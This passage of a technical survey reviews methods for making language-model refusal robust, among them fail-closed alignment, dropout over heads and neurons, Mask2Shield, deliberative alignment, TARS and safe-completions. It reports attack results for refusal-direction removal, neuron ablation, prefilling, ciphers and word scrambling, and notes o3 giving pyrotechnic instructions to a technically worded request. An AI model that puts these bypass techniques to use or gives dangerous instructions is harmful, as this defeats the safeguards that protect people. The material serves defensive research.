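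The row for p = 0.5 uses the recommended setting, but its 3.3% under removal of a new direction differs from the 0.2% in the main results. Small differences in this table may therefore be noise. The drop from 73.5% to 3.3% is much too large to be noise, although it was measured on one model.

### Spread out or replaced?

A model that refuses without its original refusal direction may have spread refusal over several directions, or it may have built one new direction that does the same job. If refusal is spread out, it may or may not be redundant. Removing further directions can distinguish these possibilities:

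| What training built | Original direction removed | One new direction removed | Several new directions removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replacement | refuses | complies | complies |
| Several directions, not redundant | refuses | refuses less often | attack success rises steadily |
| Several redundant directions | refuses | refuses | refuses until few or none remain |

At p = 0.3, DeepRefusal behaves as expected if training had replaced the original refusal direction with a new one. Attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time when the researchers removed the original direction and 73.5% of the time when they removed a new one. The pattern is weaker for Llama-2-7B at p = 0.5, where the rates were 0.0% and 36.9%. A test that removed only the original direction would have missed the models' vulnerability to removing the new one.

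In Llama-3-8B at p = 0.5, however, removing a new difference-in-means direction had little effect. Xie and colleagues also tried removing directions found by other methods, including Wollschläger and colleagues' method, and attack success never exceeded 1.3%. But they do not say whether they searched for all of these directions again in the trained model. Coalson and Hong did search again, and a single optimized direction raised attack success to 37.5%. The refusal behavior therefore still depended substantially, but not entirely, on one direction.

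The best evidence on ReFAT comes from *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026), which trained its own ReFAT models and then optimized sets of directions to remove from them. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the model still refused more than 30% of harmful requests, the study's threshold, for every number of directions removed. If training had only moved refusal to a single new direction, refusals should have collapsed. But 30% is a low threshold, and the original model still refused 31.2% of harmful requests with four directions removed. The ReFAT model also refused 18.2% to 26.4% of harmless requests in these tests, so some of its resistance may come from refusing more of everything.

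The wording of the refusals may also affect how far refusal spreads. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with about one billion weights, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and traced its refusal direction to the training loss on the first token of each refusal. When refusals all begin the same way, the gradients concentrate in a few directions. Labunets measured this with the stable rank of a matrix A:

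$$\text{stable rank}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The singular values σ measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The stable rank is 1 if the matrix acts along only one direction and k if it acts equally along k directions. Training on refusals with varied openings could raise the stable rank, and it made refusal harder to remove. ReFAT and DeepRefusal change the activations but still train on written refusals, so repetitive openings could push them towards a single replacement direction.

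Recomputing the direction does not guarantee redundancy either. Coalson and Hong trained a comparison version of Llama-3-8B by removing only the latest direction each time, which resembles a slow form of ReFAT, and the model's refusal directions were not redundant. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model could keep relying on earlier directions because training had stopped removing them.

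## Training redundant refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, keeps every earlier refusal direction removed as training continues, so the model cannot go back to relying on an old one. In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. Ordinary chat models are fail-open, because removing one refusal direction is often enough to make them answer harmful requests.

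Ordinary models have some backup refusal mechanisms. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), removing one feature (a pattern extracted from the model's activations) reactivated later features critical to refusal. But these backups evidently do not make up for losing the main refusal direction.

### The training loop

Fail-closed alignment repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues.
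2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while the whole list is missing from its activations, at every layer and token position.

After k rounds the list contains r₁ to r_k. The removal is a projection:

$$P_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The columns of Q_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the directions on the list. The directions themselves may not be perpendicular, so removing them one at a time can leave a component along an earlier one. For example, suppose that r₁ = (1, 0, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3, 2, 5). Removing r₁ gives (0, 2, 5), and then removing r₂ gives (−0.96, 0.72, 5), which again has a component along r₁. The joint projection removes both at once and gives (0, 0, 5), which has no component along either direction.

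The training loss has a safety term and a term that protects ordinary behavior:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, P_k) \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y'_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is a harmful request and y a refusal, x′ is a harmless request and y′ a helpful answer, and θ₀ is the original model. The projection applies only in the first term. The second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless requests close to the original's, which discourages it from learning to refuse everything. When the researchers raised λ from 0 to 2 in Gemma-2-2B, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. They used λ = 1 elsewhere.

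The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 XSTest prompts. In nearly all cases the original model wrote the answers, so that training would not also teach it another model's style. Gemma-2-2B did worse on both safety and over-refusal when trained on answers written in advance, mostly by Llama-3-8B.

Most of the benefit came before the tenth round. In the same model, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by round seven. Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes, far fewer than in latent adversarial training.

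### Comparison with other defenses

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights against six attacks that change only the prompt. The table averages their results over the five models:

| Training | Attack success | XSTest prompts answered | Ordinary instructions answered | General accuracy | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
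| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

The safety advantage over latent adversarial training is small (0.44 percentage points) and may be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training also did better on two of the five models. The high average for recovery examples comes mostly from Gemma-2-9B, where they barely helped (39.6%, down from 47.5%). The average on the other four models was 4.0%.

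The fail-closed models have a clearer advantage in avoiding over-refusal. Averaged over both kinds of harmless prompt, they answered 88.5%, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods. Most of that gap comes from XSTest, which was tested with only 50 prompts per model. The 200 other XSTest prompts in the training data probably helped. Even so, Llama-2-7B answered only 46% of the XSTest prompts after training, down from 72%.

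The result held for a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, which answered every XSTest prompt after fail-closed alignment. DeepRefusal was slightly safer on this model (0.7% attack success, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed alignment) but caused heavy over-refusal.

Scrambling the word order of a request still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. Prefilling the start of the response succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but more than 80% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Training a model to use multiple refusal directions therefore does not guarantee that refusal will protect the response beyond its first few tokens. One possible reason is that all the mechanisms act at the start of the response, so a prefilled opening bypasses them together.

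### What removing ten directions shows

The main evidence for redundancy is the test described earlier, in which removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. Attack success reached 97% in a variant trained with only the latest direction removed in each round.

However, the tenth round trains the model in the same condition as this test, with all ten directions missing. The variant never trained in that condition. The 1% result shows that the model learned to refuse in this state, including on new requests, but it is not an independent test of whether the model would refuse after other kinds of damage.

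The ten directions may not all be working backups. On harmful prompts, the first five had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. The similarities for directions six to ten were close to zero on both. If the model still refuses with all ten removed, its refusal must depend on something else.

Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds push the model towards nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions cannot capture. For example, a model might refuse when two signals have the same sign, whether positive or negative. The average of each signal over harmful prompts could then be zero, so neither direction would stand out.

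The search may also have missed useful directions. It accepts a new direction even if it is nearly a combination of earlier ones, and the activation measurements count only the part at right angles to the earlier ones. That part could be small and unimportant. The 17.0% attack success after a fresh search in Llama-3-8B supports this explanation, because it shows that the ten rounds had not found every useful direction. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

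Llama-3-8B did worst on that test. In Llama-2-7B and the two Gemma models, attacks that removed a freshly optimized direction succeeded only 0.0% to 1.5% of the time. In the final Gemma models, adding any one of six directions to the 2B model, or any one of four to the 9B model, still reduced the share of harmless prompts answered to below 80%.

In Llama-3-8B, prompt attacks that use optimized text weakened all five active directions by 10% to 15%. Two attacks that rewrite the prompt weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that some directions always stay active enough to trigger a refusal. The low attack success rates fit this conclusion, although the attacks weakened all five directions.

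### Redundancy across attention heads

Researchers have also tried to spread refusal over more of a model's components. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* does this with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On harmful requests, training switches off each attention head with probability 0.5 and doubles the output of the rest to compensate. The loss is

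$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x;\, \text{half the heads off})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with α = 0.2 and no dropout on harmless requests. The researchers collected the answers for both terms from the original model, using 256 harmful instructions.

Before this training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers when the researchers switched off the 50 heads, out of 1,024, most aligned with the refusal direction. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more gradually as they switched off more heads, even though they recomputed the refusal direction for the trained model. But a low rate of harmful answers in this test can also mean the model is confused. With 200 heads off, the original Qwen-7B responded to 46% of requests by saying it was not sure what the user meant.

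Training also made prompt attacks much less effective. Four attacks had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time on the original models. After training, they succeeded at most 2% of the time on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen, and at most 21% on Qwen2. The researchers had found that successful attacks reduce the contribution of the most important heads, which could explain the improvement. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also reports that attacks suppress particular heads.

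The training had only small side effects. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about one point in three models and did not fall in the fourth. Over-refusal on a difficult set of OR-Bench prompts changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, though Llama-2 already refused 79% of them.

The reported results compare the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same data without dropout, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from dropout itself. Random dropout also rarely removes a whole group of important heads. If a model relied on eight heads, dropout at a rate of 0.5 would turn off all eight only about 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸), so the model would seldom have to work without any of them during training.

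### Redundancy across neurons

Several methods instead target the neurons that matter most. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that an MLP neuron, unlike an attention head, cannot compare tokens, so it can only transform safety signals already in the residual stream. Spreading refusal over more heads therefore does not necessarily spread it over more neurons.

The methods differ in what they do with the important neurons during training:

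- **Strengthen them.** SN-Tune, from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tunes the neurons it identifies as crucial for safety. This gives the model no reason to build a backup.
- **Freeze them.** SafeNeuron keeps them fixed during preference tuning so that other weights learn additional safety responses.
- **Switch them off.** Mask2Shield, from Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, trains the model to refuse without them. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also trains models to stay safe with their main safety neurons suppressed.
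- **Switch them off and add dropout.** Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, call this distributed safety alignment. It switches off 8,000 important neurons throughout training and a random 15% of the others at each step, so that refusal does not settle in a new small group.

Freezing the important neurons leaves them active, so the model can still use them to produce the refusals in its training data. Mask2Shield instead switches them off for up to 50 tokens of each refusal, so the model must produce those tokens without them. On harmless requests, it leaves every neuron active and uses a KL term to keep the model close to the original.

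Ying and colleagues tested ten models with 313 harmful requests. After training each model with Mask2Shield, they searched again for its safety neurons and switched those off. Attack success ranged from 26% to 89% in the original models and from 0.3% to 14% in the trained ones. On one standard set of requests, a different attack that removes neurons over five rounds succeeded about 96% of the time against the original versions of four models and at most 6% of the time after Mask2Shield.

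The training raised accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems from 73.6% to 79.4% in Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma-7B. The check for needless refusals used only arithmetic problems, which are a poor test of how a model treats harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Many neurons, one direction

Xie, Shi and colleagues tested whether redundancy across neurons also protects against direction removal. The table gives attack success for two models:

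| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, neurons off | Qwen2.5-7B, direction removed | Llama-3.2-3B, neurons off | Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 89.1% | 95.5% | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| SN-Tune | 87.2% | 94.6% | 53.0% | 28.1% |
| DPO on safety data | 78.3% | 94.2% | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| SafeNeuron | 58.5% | 94.2% | 6.4% | 36.1% |
| Distributed safety alignment | 2.9% | 92.3% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

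In Qwen2.5-7B, distributed safety alignment almost eliminated refusal's dependence on a small group of neurons but hardly changed its dependence on one direction in the residual stream. This is possible because many neurons can add the same direction. If 100 neurons each contribute enough of it to cause a refusal, switching off 99 leaves the refusal intact, while removing the direction cancels all 100 contributions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same training protected refusal against both interventions, so the outcome depends on the model.

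The training data also accounts for much of the improvement. Training Qwen2.5-7B without switching off neurons, without dropout, or without either still cut attack success under the neuron test from 89.1% to between 6.7% and 12.1%. The full method lowered it to 2.9%. The researchers also repeatedly found and removed the neurons that mattered most at that point. New neurons took over each time, and the model still refused after two rounds, which is more direct evidence of redundancy.

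Redundancy across directions may extend more readily to neurons. In the neuron test described earlier, fail-closed models lost much more general accuracy than the original models before attacks succeeded at a high rate.

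## Safety training that uses the model's reasoning

Nearly all the methods so far train models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its thinking, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and then answers. Developers can train such a model to consider in the trace whether a request is safe. If refusal then depends on what the model writes there, it may be harder to isolate in one direction or a few neurons. But the trace may only justify a decision the model has already made.

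### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, describes how the company taught o1 and related reasoning models to apply its written safety policy. The training has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give this model safety-related prompts, each with the part of the policy that covers it. The model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that can also read the policy filters the results.
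3. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same judge scoring the responses.

Because step 3 deletes the policy text, the model must learn the policy to write reasoning that refers to it. In earlier methods, developers used such policies only to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

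In one published example, a user asks in a simple letter cipher how to take payments that are untraceable by police. The model decodes the message in its reasoning trace, compares it with the policy and refuses. Frank found that a cipher largely disabled the refusal gate in ordinary chat models, perhaps because those models decoded the text too late in the network. A reasoning model can write the decoded text into its trace, where every layer can then process it.

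OpenAI reports that o1 balanced resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks with answering harmless XSTest prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. However, these models differ in much more than their safety training. The blogger thezvi also notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks were essentially designed for models without o1's safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes some remaining unsafe behavior to the base model.

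### TARS

OpenAI did not disclose the full procedure. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), which uses no written policy. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with no reasoning training.

Training began with brief fine-tuning on about 3,600 reasoning traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. The answers did not all have to be safe, because this stage only teaches the model to reason in varied ways. Longer fine-tuning left less variety for reinforcement learning to work with and led to worse results.

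Reinforcement learning then used 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The harmless ones included OR-Bench prompts that only look dangerous. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

The format term is 1 if the model marks the start and end of its trace correctly and 0 otherwise. For the safety term, a moderation program scores the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. The safety term is 1 if the highest score s is below 0.1, and 1 − s otherwise. The program scores only the answer, so the trace affects the safety term only through the answer it leads to. A separate model scores helpfulness.

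The training needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model learned that a short refusal always gets full reward. Its responses became much shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests too.

To separate the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning, the researchers compared TARS with three alternatives trained on matching data with similar compute: supervised fine-tuning on traces, DPO on traces, and reinforcement learning without traces. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and plotted resistance to four attacks against the share of XSTest prompts answered. TARS had the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning without traces came second, ahead of supervised fine-tuning on traces, so traces alone do not explain the improvement.

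TARS also did slightly better than a rerouted Llama-3-8B, which is over five times as large. Kim and colleagues retrained the rerouted Llama model without XSTest prompts for this comparison, which avoids the problem described earlier with the released version. A rerouted Mistral-7B refused many harmless prompts and often produced gibberish.

On a set of harmful prompts, the model's reasoning traces averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for requests for professional advice, where the right response is less obvious.

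### Adding reasons to refusals

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what written reasoning adds to supervised fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o write reasoning for each answer in a set of 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, then fine-tuned base models on the same examples with and without the reasoning.

They also noticed that the reasoning and the answer did not always agree. About 15% of the failures they examined combined sound reasoning with an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning with a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole response as one unit. Their variant, AW-DPO, gives the reasoning (R) and the answer (A) separate losses:

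$$\mathcal{L} = w_R\,\mathcal{L}_R + w_A\,\mathcal{L}_A, \qquad w_R = \frac{g_R}{g_R + g_A}, \quad w_A = \frac{g_A}{g_R + g_A}$$

Here g is the difference in harmfulness between the worse and better versions of that part. If the two traces differ by 0.2 and the two answers by 0.6, the answer gets three-quarters of the weight.

The table gives average attack success over 20 kinds of rewording, followed by accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test:

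| Base model | Refusals without reasoning | Refusals with reasoning | With reasoning, then AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% / 43.8% | 7.6% / 44.1% | 3.4% / 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% / 52.0% | 7.6% / 51.6% | 0.6% / 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% / 60.5% | 5.4% / 58.9% | 0.8% / 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% / 48.3% | 6.6% / 55.4% | 0.9% / 54.7% |

Adding reasons made every model safer. Much of the further improvement came from preference tuning in general, since ordinary DPO on the same data reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B to 1.8%, compared with 0.8% for AW-DPO. AW-DPO's weights also depend on a judge that is sensitive to wording. When the researchers reworded its instructions, its scores for the reasoning correlated at only 0.58 with the original ones. The researchers did not test over-refusal.

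### Safe answers instead of refusals

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed the goal of deliberative alignment at OpenAI. Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, so its response can depend too much on the request's wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question sounded technical, but refused when the same question was reworded to sound more malicious.

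Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model may answer fully, give general guidance without dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the reward is helpfulness h times safety s, each between 0 and 1. These illustrative scores show the effect:

| Response to a risky question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
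| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so the model can still earn a good reward when it has to decline.

The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training, that were otherwise the same. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the safe-completion version was safer where the user's intent was unclear and similarly safe elsewhere. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its response more helpful 53%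 of the time and the refusal-trained version's more helpful 30% of the time.

When the safe-completion model failed, its answers tended to be less harmful. OpenAI saw a larger difference between its released models. Among unsafe answers to biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but these models differ in many other ways.

This training makes a refusal mechanism harder to find. If a model answers a dangerous question with general advice, a search for refusal phrases counts the answer as compliance, and a direction computed from refused and answered prompts may not capture whatever makes the model withhold the details. Removing that direction might stop the model from refusing without making its answers more dangerous. Yuan and colleagues did not examine activations, so this remains untested. Researchers would still have some refusals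 to study, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse when a user states a clear intent to cause harm.

### Testing whether safety depends on reasoning

If safety in these models depends on reasoning, three claims should hold:

- The written reasoning causes the safety decision, so changing the trace changes the outcome.
- Damaging the model's general reasoning ability makes it less safe.
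- Researchers cannot read the decision from the activations before the reasoning starts.

### Changing the written reasoning

One test is to fix a trace and sample several answers after it. Let z be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let q be the share of refusals after one particular trace. For a given prompt, the variance in the outcome has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

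The first part is the variation that remains after the trace is fixed, and the second is the variation between traces. If half the traces always lead to refusal and half never do, the first part is zero because the trace determines whether the model refuses. The second part is zero if q is 0.5 for every trace, because the trace then doesn't affect the chance of refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that fixing the reasoning trace greatly reduced the variance in whether four open models refused. In distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) refines the test by sampling eight traces per prompt, cutting each at five points from 20% to 100% of its length, and sampling answers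 from every cut. This can show when the outcome becomes settled, but not for requests the model always refuses, because their outcome doesn't vary.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied such requests. They chose 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused, then changed its activations, its trace or both:

| Refusal direction subtracted? | Reasoning trace | Requests answered |
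|---|---|---|
| No | original | 0% |
| Yes | original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | none | 70% |
| Yes | newly written with the direction subtracted | 94% |
| No | the same newly written trace | 48% |

The last row is the best evidence that the trace matters. The activations were no longer altered, yet replacing the trace raised compliance from 0% to 48%. The 70% result is harder to interpret because there was no test of removing the trace alone, which might have been enough for the model to answer some of these requests.

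In other cases, reasoning makes a model less safe. Poorly aligned models refused more often when *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* cut their reasoning traces short and made them answer immediately. This is consistent with the results in the table. Yang and colleagues selected requests that the model refused, so its traces for those requests favored refusal.

A model trained on reasoning traces can also stay safe when it answers without reasoning first. When Hu and colleagues made their trained Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning, average attack success rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. Their training had apparently also taught the model to refuse directly.

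Similarly, the TARS model did not always need an intact trace to answer safely. Kim and colleagues optimized text in the prompt so that the model would begin a harmful answer where its reasoning should be. The model sometimes wrote that harmful answer, closed the trace, and then gave a safe answer. An intact trace was still associated with greater safety, as the attack succeeded 7.2% of the time when the model closed its trace properly and 16.2% when it did not close it at all.

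### Damaging general reasoning

Hu and colleagues tested whether safety depends on reasoning ability in ordinary chat models, before any of their own training. They trained a classifier on each attention head to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. They then switched off the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose classifiers were most accurate:

| Model | Reasoning accuracy, before and after | Safe responses, before and after |
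|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

The models reasoned much worse but still scored almost perfectly on safety. Hu and colleagues conclude that current safety training produces superficial refusals that do not depend on deep reasoning. This is plausible for the openly harmful requests in the test, but recognizing a disguised request may take more reasoning. The safety score also counts any response without harmful content as safe, so a damaged model could score well by writing nonsense.

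The choice of heads is another weakness. In the two models that the researchers describe in detail, classifiers in the first 11 layers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so the selected heads may have had little specific connection to reasoning. Switching off random heads in the same layers would have helped to check this, but the researchers report no such control. The experiment also provides little evidence about models that have learned to reason about safety.

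Better general reasoning does not reliably make a model safer. Among reasoning models, Hu and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 47.2% for Phi-4-reasoning but 5.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, found that the three safest were all reasoning models, and credited their reasoning. But the models' developers also used different safety data, so the ranking cannot show whether the reasoning or the data made those three safer.

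### The safety tax

Safety training can itself damage reasoning, which provides another test of the link. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests, using either refusals with a short, fixed trace or examples with long traces from a dataset called SafeChain:

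| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long safety traces | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not fall. The tax was 30.9 points for training on short refusals and 7.1 for training on long traces. The model trained on short refusals reasoned worst but was also the safest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety needs good general reasoning.

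The short traces may have taught the model to stop thinking early, even on mathematics problems, and the data contained no ordinary reasoning examples to counteract this. The loss of reasoning accuracy also varied between models. In LIMO-32B, long safety traces lowered accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model became no safer, so refusal alone does not explain the loss. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the safety traces did less damage there because they came from a similar DeepSeek model.

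Later work found much smaller losses in reasoning. *STAR-1* (2025) trained five models on 1,000 examples that reason about safety policies, and reports that safety improved by an average of 40.0% while reasoning declined by 1.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several other remedies, including one that, during safety training, freezes the weights most critical for reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) argues for reinforcement learning because too much supervised fine-tuning can impair reasoning, and the safety gains from supervised fine-tuning often don't carry over to different model architectures.

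### Reading the decision before the reasoning

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports that a model's decision about a request can be read out early, but cautions that this is not necessarily a fault, because some requests are clear enough to judge immediately. A strong early signal on an obvious request for bomb-making instructions is weak evidence of whether reasoning helps with ambiguous requests.

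Kim and colleagues compared activations on attack prompts and harmless XSTest prompts before the model had written any reasoning. The two groups were further apart after TARS than after any of the alternatives, including reinforcement learning without traces. Training the model to reason therefore seems to change how it represents the prompt itself. But the researchers measured the gap in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. The attack prompts also contained optimized strings of odd text, which could have made them easy to distinguish from the harmless prompts.

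A model may still comply after its activations clearly indicate refusal early in its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a classifier to predict refusal from activations and applied it throughout the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose to a plateau as high as in well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the trace, and the models then complied.

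A small number of attention heads seemed to cause the drop in the refusal score. Switching off about 3% of the heads, chosen because they lowered the score, reduced attack success below 10%. In one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, lowered attack success on plain requests from 32.0% to 5.0% and general accuracy by one point. Training on all the examples lowered attack success to 2.5% and accuracy by two points.

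The study interprets the plateau as an intention to refuse. It may instead reflect recognition of harm, because the classifier was trained on harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary requests that it answered, so the two groups differed in both harmfulness and refusal. That would match Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

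### A second route to refusal

Models can lose much of their reasoning ability and still refuse, which suggests that refusal and general reasoning don't share a single route. Replacing the reasoning trace can change the outcome, so the trace is not always an account given after the decision. It seems to work best as a second route to the decision, alongside one that runs directly from the prompt through the activations.

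The experiment by Yang and colleagues on the DeepSeek model gives a rough idea of how far each route can replace the other. Subtracting the refusal direction while keeping the original trace made the model answer 39 requests. Replacing only the trace made it answer 48, and doing both made it answer 94. At most 87 requests (39 + 48) could have needed only one change, so at least 7 needed both. If all of the 39 were also among the 48, the number that needed both could be around 46 (94 − 48). For those requests, either route was enough for refusal, which is redundancy in the sense used earlier. The lower figure of 7 could be noise, because the program that judged refusals agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

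Other work on refusal directions suggests that reasoning models rely less on a single direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction from reasoning models increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models and noticeably reduced general ability. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction computed at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing one computed at the last token of the reasoning trace turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the trace stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. A gradient search might still find a more effective direction.

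Which route matters more probably depends on the request and the training. The model may decide how to respond to an obviously harmful request before it writes its reasoning trace, so that the trace only explains the decision, but the trace's opening sentence can determine the response to an ambiguous request. The experiment that swapped traces used one distilled model with 8 billion weights, and nobody has repeated it on o1, whose full traces OpenAI does not release. Yang and colleagues write that a model with both routes is harder to control through its activations alone, but that its trace gives attackers another target.

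## Safety data in pretraining

The methods covered so far mostly start from a pretrained model that can already write harmful text. Developers can instead change the pretraining data by removing harmful documents, rewriting them or adding text about safe behavior. Comparing the resulting models with ones made safe only after pretraining should show whether safety introduced earlier is harder to remove.

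In an early version of this approach, Korbak and colleagues conditioned pretraining on scores for how well the text matched human preferences (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023). *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting models, with around 100 million weights, were less toxic than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning.

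### Rewriting harmful web text

Maini and colleagues built a much fuller recipe and tested it on models with 1.7 billion weights. They first scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model and a smaller classifier each gave a score, and the researchers kept the higher one so that less harmful text would slip through. What happened next depended on the score:

- **Score 0.** The document stayed as it was.
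- **Scores 1 to 3.** A language model rewrote the document to keep its facts and explain its risks. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
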